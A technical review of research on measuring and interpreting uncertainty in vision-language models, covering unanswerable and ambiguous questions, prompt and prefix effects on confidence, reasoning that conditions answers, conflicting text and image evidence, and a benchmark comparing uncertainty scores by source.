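Chandu and colleagues found that VLMs were often overconfident when they answered unanswerable questions and much less confident when they admitted not knowing. Plain accuracy misses this, so they propose confidence-weighted accuracy. A language model gives each response a mark $a$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, with "I don't know" counting as right on an unanswerable question. The VLM then judges whether its own response is correct, and its confidence $c$ is P(True), with "yes" and "no" as the two options. The score for one response is

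$$S = \begin{cases} a\,c & \text{if } a > 0, \\ -c & \text{if } a = 0. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer of "10 ml" with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9. If the model answers "How warm is the liquid?" with "20 °C" and a confidence of 0.8, it scores −0.8. If it instead answers "I don't know" with a confidence of 0.6, it scores 0.6.

Across the model variants that Chandu and colleagues compared on the inpainted images, the measure rose with accuracy and fell with calibration error, as they intended. But it doesn't reward honest confidence in general. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and the mark is either 0 or 1, the expected score is

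$$p\,c - (1 - p)\,c = c\,(2p - 1).$$

When an answer's probability of being correct, $p$, is above one half, expected confidence-weighted accuracy is highest at a confidence of $c = 1$. A model that gets six of ten questions right scores 0.12 on average if it gives each answer an accurate confidence of 0.6, and 0.20 if it gives each a confidence of 1. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 with the accurate confidence and 0.40 with a confidence of 1. Confidence-weighted accuracy penalises overconfidence only on answers that are more likely wrong than right. It is therefore suitable for evaluating a model that answers unanswerable questions, but not one that is right slightly more often than not.

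### Thirteen ways to spoil an exam question

Madhusudhan and colleagues built A-MMMU from the science, engineering and medical questions of MMMU, a multi-discipline benchmark. A-MMMU has 300 answerable questions and 253 unanswerable ones. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, all from 2025, with three prompts. The first asked for an answer with a brief explanation, the second also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the third asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt had a standard version, which left the models free to abstain, and a version that stated consequences for wrong answers.

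The warning had a large effect when the prompt asked for a brief explanation. The column for abstentions on answerable questions is calculated from the overall abstention rates that Madhusudhan and colleagues report.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable, standard | Abstained on unanswerable, warned | Abstained on answerable, warned (computed) | Accuracy on answerable, standard and warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
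| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 5% | 60.7%, 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 11% | 68.3%, 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 2% | 50.0%, 47.3% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have some sense of doubt that ordinary prompts suppress. The computed column supports this conclusion, since Claude abstained roughly nine times as often on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. If the warning had only made the models more cautious overall, abstention would have risen about equally on both.

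Adding a second agent that could overrule the answer made abstention less selective. When both agents used Claude, with step-by-step reasoning and the warning, the system abstained on 92.1% of the unanswerable questions but also on about 52% of the answerable ones (again computed from the overall rate).

The thirteen edits fall into four families. The table below shows abstention rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

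| Family | Edits | Questions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing visual information | Crop away half the image from one edge; cover at least 70% of it with black rectangles; lay a grey veil over it and mask its labels | 80 | 26.2% |
| Occlusion ambiguity | Draw nine black bars across the image; divide its brightness by 15; blur most of it and mask its labels | 60 | 43.3% |
| Semantic unanswerability | Ask about an unrelated phenomenon; ask for a comparison or context that the image lacks; ask for an impossibly precise measurement or hidden property; mention something that isn't there | 65 | 78.5% |
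| Adversarial ambiguity | Make two or more options defensible; ask about invented visual elements; add a premise that contradicts the given conditions | 48 | 45.8% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues explain the pattern by how obvious the defect in each item is. If a question asks about a nonexistent part of a diagram, the problem is apparent from the wording. If the question is ordinary but the diagram is half-masked, the model may try to answer from what is still visible. Darkness or blur over the whole picture is visible damage, which would explain why models abstained somewhat more often in those cases. Lan and colleagues found a similar contrast, with two of their models choosing "unknown" for most noisy images but few blackened ones.

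However, the gap between 26.2% and 78.5% may partly reflect differences in the original questions, because a program applied image edits only to questions that depend on the image and reserved text changes for questions where the image matters less. The family names are also imprecise. Asking about invented visual elements and adding a contradictory premise both create false premises, so 45.8% does not measure only how Claude handles ambiguity.

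Disagreement among sampled answers was a poor warning sign on the same questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues sampled ten answers from Claude for each question and counted an abstention whenever no answer had a majority. This flagged only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions; on the rest, a majority of the samples gave the same answer. It also rejected enough correct answers to lower accuracy on the answerable questions to 49.0%.

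### When the right option disappears

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty rises when the correct answer is removed from a list of options. They gave 12 VLMs 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as MRI scans, X-rays and microscope slides. For each answer, they computed eight uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and the negative log-probability of the chosen option letter.

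Each question also came in two altered versions. One added "None of the options is correct" as an extra wrong choice, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The other replaced the right option with that statement, making it the correct choice, and accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Molmo-7B dropped from 33.9% to 1.6%, so it almost never chose the statement when it was correct.

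Average uncertainty changed little when accuracy fell. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by 32.7 points, while average uncertainty changed by between −1.9 and +4.6 points on a normalised scale, depending on the uncertainty score. Calibration error rose for every model and every uncertainty score.

An example with option probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives "5 ml" a probability of 0.1, "10 ml" 0.6 and "15 ml" 0.3. The entropy is 0.90 nats. If "None" replaces "10 ml" and gets a weight of only 0.05, while the other two keep their weights, rescaling the three to sum to 1 gives 0.22 for "5 ml", 0.67 for "15 ml" and 0.11 for "None". The entropy falls slightly, to 0.85 nats, and the model is now more confident in "15 ml" than it was in the right answer, "10 ml". Rescaling hides that all three remaining options had low weights. A score that summed the unscaled weights would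 drop from 1 to 0.45.

Uncertainty on the original question gave some indication of which right answers would later turn wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the negative log-probability of the option letter separated these answers from those that stayed right with an AUROC of 0.80 when "None" was an extra choice and 0.65 when it replaced the right option. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.63. Fazla and colleagues call the prediction reliable in the abstract, but say in the results that the signal is not yet strong or consistent enough to predict individual changes.

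It also requires the intact question, so if a clinician's list lacks the right diagnosis from the start, there is no original version on which to measure uncertainty. The result is better suited to testing a model before use, to find answers that depend on a well-formed list.

### When several answers are right

A question can be ambiguous even when the image contains all the evidence needed to answer it. Suppose a photograph shows two bottles with legible labels, one for 10 ml and the other for 5 ml. If a model asked for "the dose" answers "10 ml" in half its samples and "5 ml" in the other half, the semantic entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, even though each answer is right for one of the bottles. If the model always answers "10 ml", the entropy is 0, but a user who meant the other bottle gets the wrong dose. The best short answer gives both doses and identifies the bottle for each. If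 the model always gives that answer, the entropy is also 0.

Splitting the entropy makes the difference clearer. Let $Y$ be the meaning of the answer and $R$ the bottle that the answer refers to. Then

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; R \mid x) + H(Y \mid R, x).$$

The first term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which bottle is meant. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the bottle is fixed. With two legible labels and an even choice between them, the terms are 0.69 and 0 nats. If a smudge on the second label makes "5 ml" and "8 ml" equally likely, the total, which is all an ordinary entropy score gives, rises to 1.04 nats. Of this, 0.69 still comes from the choice of bottle and 0.35 comes from the smudge. Asking "Which bottle?" removes the 0.69, and a cleaner photograph removes the 0.35.

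Chandu and colleagues class ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, but a model can often remove it by asking the user. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) introduces ClearVQA, a benchmark in which a model asks a clarifying question and then answers using the user's reply. The benchmark covers ambiguous referents, unclear intent (as in "How is it?") and spelling errors that obscure the meaning.

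A model that asks for clarification every time would be tiresome to use. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, object that such a model does not adapt to the degree of ambiguity. They sort questions into four levels by how many things each could reasonably refer to. Level 0 questions are unambiguous. For the other levels, they score each object in the photograph by size and position and count the prominent ones. If there is one, the model should work out what "this" means and answer. If there are two or three, it should list the answers, and if there are five or more, it should ask. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and human annotators checked the 3,600 in the test set.

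The table gives the share of responses that matched the intended strategy. "Told" means the prompt described the four strategies. The tuned model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM that Jang and Kim trained on AQuA.

| Level and intended response | GPT-5 | GPT-5, told | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, told | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: answer | 89.7% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
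| 1: infer the referent and answer | 0.7% | 59.0% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 77.0% |
| 2: list the answers | 0.3% | 10.7% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 82.2% |
| 3: ask | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 30.1% | 86.3% |

The low scores at Level 1 are mostly an artefact of the labels. If a hot dog fills the picture and the question is what toppings are on "this", a model that replies only "mustard and ketchup" has interpreted the question correctly. The scoring puts that reply at Level 0 because the reference answer first explains what "this" refers to. Jang and Kim combined Levels 0 and 1 into a single choice, answering directly, when they asked people which strategy they preferred.

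At Levels 2 and 3 the failure is real, since GPT-5 by default almost never listed alternatives or asked for clarification. But people don't fully agree on the boundary either. Their majority choice matched the intended strategy for only 32 of 50 questions at each level. The tuned model therefore probably scored higher partly because it learned AQuA's own rules, such as how many objects are too many to list.

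Clarification works when a model asks for it. In a test on 100 Level 3 questions, Jang and Kim gave the tuned model one hint about the intended object, and it then answered 80% correctly.

It is hard to get a model to ask for clarification only when a question is ambiguous. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested three VLMs with about 8 billion parameters and found that they hardly ever asked for clarification on ambiguous ClearVQA questions. Qwen3-VL asked on 44% of them when its prompt told it to ask about unclear referents. Combining the prompt with steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states during generation, raised this to 92%, while steering alone reached only 3%. The combination also made the models ask about clear questions or list answers to them.

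Riedler and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on hidden states to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used its prediction to steer the model towards or away from asking for clarification or listing possible answers. Averaged over ClearVQA and AQuA and the three models, the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%. The classifier was right on 93.8% of the AQuA test questions but only 77.2% of those from ClearVQA. Wording may account for some of that gap, because AQuA's Level 0 questions deliberately avoid words such as "this" and "that".

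## Model-side cues: how the text before an answer changes confidence

A model-side cue, such as a user's guess or the model's own opening words, can change the model's confidence even when the image and question stay the same.

### The same photograph with three openings

Call the text immediately before the answer the prefix, $r$. Given an image $v$ and a question $q$, the model assigns an answer $a$ the probability

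$$p(a \mid v, q, r).$$

Varying only $r$ keeps the evidence fixed, but the probability can still change. The invented numbers below are for a slightly smudged label and three ways of starting the answer.

| Opening | "10 ml" | "15 ml" | "5 ml" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "The dose is" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 nats |
| Hedging: "It's hard to be sure, but the dose might be" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 nats |
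| Assertive: "The dose is clearly" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 nats |

The most likely answer is 10 ml in every row, so a system that always picks the most likely answer would be equally accurate with all three openings. But if the system withheld answers with an entropy above 1 nat, it would withhold only the answer after the hedged opening. If the label says 15 ml, the assertive opening makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

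The neutral row is no better a measure of the model's true confidence than the other rows. "The dose is" is a prefix too, and even with an empty prefix, the instructions and the question still come before the answer. An experiment can measure how much confidence changes from one prefix to another, but it can't measure confidence without any context.

### Five cues and their controls

| Cue | How to simulate it | A control |
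|---|---|---|
| Hedging or assertive opening | Start the answer with "It might be" or "It's clearly" | A neutral opening of the same length |
| Suggested answer | Add "I think it's 15 ml" to the prompt | The same number in an irrelevant remark, such as "I bought it on the 15th" |
| The model's own earlier answer | Leave it in the conversation and ask again | The same words, attributed to the user |
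| The model's reasoning so far | Cut the reasoning at different points, or mask parts of it | Equally long random masks |
| Text that contradicts the image | Add a passage that gives another dose | A passage of similar length that gives weaker support |

The controls are necessary because the effects of length and wording can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. The hedging opening in the example is seven words longer than "The dose is". A neutral opening of the same length, such as "In reply to the question you asked, the dose is", controls for this difference. The hedge also makes "around" a more likely next word, so the probability of "10" can drop just because the number would come one word later. Comparing the candidate doses only with one another avoids this problem. Using several hedges is better than using one, because any single phrase has its own quirks.

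### Hedges and assertions in text-only models

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, ran this kind of experiment on text-only language models. They wrote 50 openings, from "I would need to double check but maybe it's" to "I'm certain it's", and placed each one between a trivia question and its answer. They tested mainly the original GPT-3, using four sets of 53 to 200 questions.

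Openings that strengthen a claim made GPT-3 less accurate, with an average accuracy of 40%, compared with 47% after openings that weaken a claim. Much of the gap came from verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that what follows is true. On questions about capital cities, accuracy was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other openings. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 79.3% after strengthening openings and 82.2% after weakening ones on one of the four question sets.

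Hedges also spread the probability more evenly over the possible next words. On one set, the entropy averaged 2.98 after weakening openings and 2.92 after strengthening ones; on the capitals, it averaged 3.08 and 2.88. GPT-3 was less confident after a hedge but right more often, so comparing its confidence across the two kinds of opening would have led someone to trust the less accurate answers.

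Zhou and colleagues checked whether unusual phrasing could explain the differences in accuracy. They measured each opening's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability, and found almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). They suggest instead that GPT-3 was imitating patterns in its training text. In a popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tend to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in questions. GPT-3 may therefore have continued a hedge as a helpful forum reply would.

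No VLM study appears to have isolated the effect of a hedging prefix in this way, by fixing the image and question and varying only the opening. *VisionTrap* (2025) instead counts words in the justifications that models gave for their answers to unanswerable visual questions. It reports a strong tendency towards confident language, based on 2,033 uses of "is" and 739 of "are", but "is" is common in any English text, including hedged text. Among words that better indicate confidence, the hedge "suggests" appeared more often (222 times) than the assertive "shows" (142). Because the models chose these words themselves, we can't tell from the counts how the words affected the models' confidence.

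### Wording, order and labels in the prompt

Even a prompt without hedges or hints involves arbitrary choices, such as the order of its options. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, measured how these choices affect a VLM's uncertainty. Each of their 2,000 questions showed an image with four descriptions, two true and two false, and asked for one that was true. They reworded the prompt, shuffled the options or reassigned the option labels, ten times for each kind of change. In separate tests, they altered the images' shape, orientation and noise.

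With two right options, a model can hesitate without lacking any knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore split the entropy into a part that concerns right against wrong and a part that concerns the choice among right answers:

$$H = H_{\text{epistemic}} + P(\text{correct}) \times H_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Suppose the model gives the two true descriptions a probability of 0.4 each and the two false ones 0.1 each. Merging the true descriptions into one option with probability 0.8 gives an epistemic entropy of 0.64 nats. The even choice between the two true descriptions has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which contributes 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55 nats when weighted by their combined probability. The total is 1.19 nats. Separating the two parts requires knowing the right answers, so it is useful for analysis but not in a deployed system.

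Averaging over reworded prompts made GPT-4o's probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| How GPT-4o's probabilities were obtained | AUROC, VL-Checklist images | AUROC, CREPE images |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.735 | 0.580 |
| The same prompt, ten times | 0.723 | 0.602 |
| Ten reworded prompts | 0.776 | 0.651 |

In the control (middle row), ten identical prompts used as much compute as ten different ones but helped little or not at all, so the gain came from varying the wording.

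In both GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B, using a single prompt changed the entropies most on questions where the model's average confidence was low, and tended to make epistemic uncertainty on those questions look smaller than it was. This is partly arithmetic, because Liu and colleagues compare one prompt with a distribution averaged over wordings, and averaging raises entropy. Suppose one wording gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, with the rest on one wrong answer. The two entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats, or 0.51 on average, but the averaged distribution (0.7 to 0.3) has an entropy of 0.61. Single prompts then look overconfident by 0.10 nats on average, even though neither wording is assertive. No such gap can arise when every wording gives the right answer 0.99.

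A suggested answer is a stronger cue than option order. According to Liu and colleagues, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) and Yadkori and colleagues (2024) found that language models copy information from the prompt more readily when they lack knowledge than when a question has several right answers. Yadkori and colleagues used this to score uncertainty by inserting hints and measuring how strongly the answers depend on them. In the bottle example, a model that switches to 15 ml as soon as a user suggests it was probably unsure of 10 ml. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this score took twenty calls to GPT-4o and reached AUROCs of 0.678 and 0.597, lower than those of the method that used ten reworded prompts.

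### Reasoning that gives the answer away

When a VLM reasons before it answers, its reasoning becomes part of the text that conditions the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the label reads 15 ml", the model will almost certainly answer "15 ml", even if the photograph is poor. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They compared how the same VLMs performed when answering directly and when prompted to think step by step.

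The main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, tracks how quickly the error rate falls as a system discards the answers with the lowest confidence. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, first without reasoning and then with it. The self-check is a version of P(True), and agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

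| Dataset | Accuracy | Sequence probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |

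With reasoning, sequence probability got worse at ranking answers on all four datasets, including the two where accuracy improved. Agreement, which Welch and colleagues describe as robust, was so on three datasets but lost half its value on pet breeds, where the self-check lost more than half.

To test their explanation, they took about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Because the answers were the same in all the reasoning conditions, differences in accuracy or answer length can't explain the recovery.

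The length of the reasoning is also unlikely to be the cause. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, and a length effect would require the opposite. However, that comparison is between different questions, and hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning. The random masks are better evidence because they leave the length unchanged.

Agreement among sampled answers is usually still a useful measure of confidence because each answer comes with its own reasoning. As in the example with two bottles, the entropy has two parts, one from the choice of reasoning and one that remains once the reasoning is fixed. Suppose six of ten attempts reach 10 ml, three reach 15 ml and one reaches 5 ml, and the model gives each attempt's conclusion a probability of 0.99 after its reasoning. The entropy within each attempt is about 0.06 nats, but across attempts it is about 0.90. Nearly all of the uncertainty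 comes from the choice of reasoning, which can't be seen in a single attempt. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all ten attempts share.

An earlier answer in the conversation also inflates the model's confidence. Welch and colleagues report an extreme form of this when a model repeatedly reasons and answers in the same context. If a user asks "Are you sure?" and then reads the token probabilities, those probabilities may mostly reflect the influence of the first answer.

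### After the model writes "wait"

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied whether a model's stated confidence changes when its own draft reasoning expresses hesitation. Markers of hesitation such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the drafts by Qwen3-VL-4B and in 57.2% of those by VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model trained to state better-calibrated confidence.

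Suppose a draft reads "The label says 15 ml. Wait, the second digit could be a zero." The experiment works as follows:

1. One copy of the draft stops just before "Wait". Another stops at the end of that sentence.
2. Both copies continue with the original final answer, so the answer can't change.
3. The model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The program records the average of these ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and divides it by 10.

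Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence differed by no more than 0.02 between the two copies in 78.5% of cases. VL-Calibration-4B's confidence stayed within that margin in only 49.0% of cases, but its ratings showed no general tendency to fall.

An unchanged rating isn't always a fault, because after "wait" the model may check the label again and confirm what it had read. Its confidence should then stay the same or rise. The design also lacks a comparison with ordinary sentences. "Wait" has a special effect only if ratings vary more across it than across a sentence without any marker.

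Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the models' reasoning. Replacing Qwen3-VL-4B's description of the image left the distribution of confidence ratings nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases, compared with 82% to 90% for VL-Calibration-4B. They take this as a sign that confidence does not depend on the reasoning, but the instructions required the new descriptions to be consistent with the image and preserve the answer, and a good confidence rating should not change when a description is only reworded.

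A stricter test compares sound reasoning with a version that contains a single wrong observation, faulty step or wrong answer. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters rated the sound version higher by only 0.05 to 0.08 on average, less than one point on the 10-point scale. Some of the errors may have been hard to spot, since another VLM asked to find the flawed version succeeded in 72% to 76% of pairs.

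Training made the stated confidence much more useful without making it depend on the reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. Hiding the whole draft from the model while it rated its confidence lowered the original model's confidence by 0.043 and raised the trained model's by 0.012, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model can learn how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty without inspecting its reasoning. That is enough for it to give hard questions lower confidence than easy ones, but not to notice a mistake on an easy question.

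Together with the masking results of Welch and colleagues, this suggests that the effect of a prefix depends on how one measures confidence. Reasoning strongly shifts the answer's token probabilities, but its content barely affects the confidence that a model of the same family states afterwards.

### A passage that contradicts the photograph

A cue can also carry evidence of its own. If a pharmacy leaflet in the prompt gives the dose as 15 ml but the label in the image reads 10 ml, the model has to resolve the conflict. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman built 2,765 such conflicts from documents, photographs and street scenes for *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026). They blurred each image at six strengths, from none to $\sigma = 32$, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. Combining the two changes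 gives 36 conditions per item.

Their measure is the log-odds of the answer in the text, $a_T$, against the answer in the image, $a_V$. Positive values favour the text. To predict it, they measure the same log-odds with neither source ($\pi_0$, the prior), with the text alone and with the image alone. Subtracting the prior from the last two gives the evidence from each source, $e_T$ and $e_V$. The prediction is

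$$\hat{s} = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0,$$

where the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for each model and dataset.

They fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded and tested the formula on new items in the other 25. It explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the four VLMs and 69% in Gemma 3, while a rule that follows the more confident source explained only 45% to 61%. The weights also carried over to black patches and to fluent passages that supported their answer less strongly, which is evidence against the idea that the models reacted only to garbled words.

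A model can follow a misleading passage without being biased towards text, because the text can supply stronger evidence than the image. On clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, presumably because the passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5-4B gave text evidence only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of image evidence, but it still favoured the text on street scenes, where the text evidence was almost three times as strong as the image evidence.

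Under the formula, blur can raise confidence in an answer that the image contradicts. In an invented example, $\beta_T = 0.6$, $\beta_V = 1$, the prior is 0.2 and the text evidence for "15 ml" is 3. A sharp label contributes −2 and a blurred one −0.5.

| Photograph | Without the leaflet | With the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | −1.8: 86% for "10 ml" | 0: evenly split |
| Blurred | −0.3: 57% for "10 ml" | 1.5: 82% for "15 ml" |

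Blur makes the model less certain without the leaflet but more certain with it, because blur removes the photograph's evidence against the leaflet's answer. With the leaflet, an uncertainty score would therefore be lower for the worse photograph. Like the measurements of Barua and colleagues, this calculation considers only two answers, so it leaves out any probability that moves to a third dose. Log-odds near zero are also ambiguous, because they can result from strong evidence for both answers or almost no evidence for either.

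### Does a cue create doubt, reveal it or only express it?

When a model reading a dose from a smudged label writes "It's hard to be sure" and then gives a doubtful answer, the hedge may have created the doubt by making other doses more likely. It may instead have reflected doubt that the smudge had already caused. Or it may have changed only how the answer sounds, while the model still gives the same dose every time.

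Two tests on sampled answers can separate these roles. One inserts a hedge where the model wouldn't have written one, and the other forces a neutral opening where the model would have hedged.

| Role of the hedge | Hedge inserted before an answer about a sharp label | Neutral opening where the model would have hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Creates doubt | Answers start to vary | Answers agree |
| Reveals doubt | Answers still agree | Answers vary anyway |
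| Changes only the expression | Answers still agree | Answers agree |

The roles can mix, as when a hedge reveals some doubt and then adds to it.

The hedges that Zhou and colleagues inserted changed both the entropy and the accuracy of GPT-3. In Welch and colleagues' experiments, reasoning increased confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Yang and colleagues' hesitation experiment held the answer fixed, so it can't show how "wait" affects answers. It shows only that the stated confidence often didn't reflect the hesitation. Models can also express doubt in their reasoning and then override it.

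Two text-only studies suggest that how uncertain a model sounds is partly separate from how uncertain it is. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the hedging in a model's answers with the answers' semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation ranged from 0.59 on one set of trivia questions to 0.05 on another. Steering the model with a single vector could make its answers sound more or less doubtful.

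In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities mostly predicted the two about equally well. After Kumaran removed what the ratings had in common with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. A low rating may therefore reflect reluctance to stand by an answer more than doubt about the evidence.

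A model's confidence can change even when the prefix and the answer stay the same. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that, in four VLMs, slight changes to an image can reverse a confidence signal's ranking of right and wrong answers without changing the wording of the answers. A study of prefixes therefore has to measure the answers and the confidence signal separately.

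When doubt begins in the image, swapping the model's opening words between photographs would show how much those words add. Suppose the answer's entropy is 0.30 nats for a sharp label with the neutral opening the model writes for it, and 1.00 for a blurred label with the hedge the model writes there. If the sharp label with that hedge gives 0.45, the hedge alone accounts for 0.15 of the 0.70-nat rise. The remaining 0.55 comes from the blur itself or from the blur and the hedge acting together. Testing the blurred label with the neutral opening would help separate these two effects.

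## How well uncertainty scores detect each source

Most of the studies so far tested one or two confidence signals on a single source, each with its own models and questions, so they can't show whether a signal that reacts to blur also reacts to an ambiguous question. VLM-UQBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, applies the same uncertainty scores to sources in the image, in the question and in the mismatch between them. It compares doubtful photographs with clean ones and also alters clean items.

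### 572 questions sorted by source

The doubtful photographs come from VizWiz, where five crowd workers per question had selected the reasons why people's answers differed. Wang and colleagues used the vote counts to sort the items into four groups, and three researchers then removed items with errors or an unclear category.

| Group | Votes required | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one for low image quality, at most two for any reason tied to the question | 150 |
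| Image | At least four for low image quality, at most two for any reason tied to the question | 150 |
| Text | At most one for low image quality, and at least three workers who call the question invalid or subjective | 150 |
| Cross-modal | All five for "ambiguous", or all five for "answer not present" | 122 |

The groups are not pure. Of the 122 cross-modal items, 113 are ambiguous and only nine lack the evidence, so this group's results mostly reflect ambiguity (such as two bottles in view) rather than missing evidence (such as an expiry date on the back). A text item can have up to four votes for missing evidence, a label people often tick when a question is invalid. Even in a separate sample of 300 items that met the clean rule, 21.4% of the crowd's answers were "unanswerable".

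Nine VLMs answered each question once by choosing the most likely token at every step and ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. Nine general uncertainty scores were then computed from the first 20 tokens of each answer. Five are familiar: sequence probability, its average per token, mean token entropy, P(True) and semantic entropy. Pointwise mutual information compares an answer's token probabilities with and without the input. Lexical similarity measures agreement between the sampled answers by their shared wording, while DegMat and LUQ measure it by how strongly one answer entails another. The three Gemini models don't expose token probabilities, so only the four scores that use sampled answers work on them.

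Wang and colleagues also ran five scores designed for VLMs on a few of the models. They never inserted a hedge or a suggested answer before a model's reply, so the benchmark doesn't test model-side cues.

### Detection differs by source and by model

Each AUROC in this test is the chance that a random item from one of the doubtful groups gets a higher uncertainty score than a random clean item, regardless of whether the model answered correctly. AUROCs in most earlier comparisons measure something different.

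| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: image, text, cross-modal | Gemma 4 12B: image, text, cross-modal |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85, 0.89, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.84, 0.81 |
| Sequence probability | 0.84, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.81, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.79, 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.27, 0.26, 0.43 | 0.29, 0.26, 0.33 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61, 0.64, 0.63 | 0.48, 0.59, 0.64 |
| VAUQ (attention mask) | 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.78 |
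| Response SVAR (attention to the image) | 0.83, 0.82, 0.68 | 0.83, 0.84, 0.71 |
| BICR (trained probe) | 0.90, 0.89, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.87, 0.80 |

Semantic entropy was least effective at detecting the cross-modal items on eight of the nine VLMs, with Gemma 4 12B as the exception. Its AUROC for that group ranged from 0.66 on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.81 on Gemma 4 12B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. With so few items, each AUROC is uncertain by 0.04 to 0.07. We therefore can't use the table to rank semantic entropy against sequence probability, though a difference as large as that between 0.54 and 0.80 is still clear.

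The choice of model affects detection about as much as the source of uncertainty does. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in AUROC was due to each. For the average of the four sampled scores, the source accounted for 57% and the model for 25%. For semantic entropy alone, the source accounted for 33% and the model for 55%. Some of the model's share for semantic entropy arises because they computed it from token probabilities on the open models and from plain counts on Gemini.

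Wang and colleagues found no sign that differences in wording explain the cross-modal results. They were a possible explanation because at least three crowd workers ticked "synonyms" as a reason the answers differed for 84% of the cross-modal items and for none of the clean items. To test this, Wang and colleagues took other VizWiz questions on which people disagreed only in wording or level of detail, and matched them with clean items on answerability and on the votes for other reasons. The sampled scores separated the two sets no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.51. However, they designed this matching after seeing the data.

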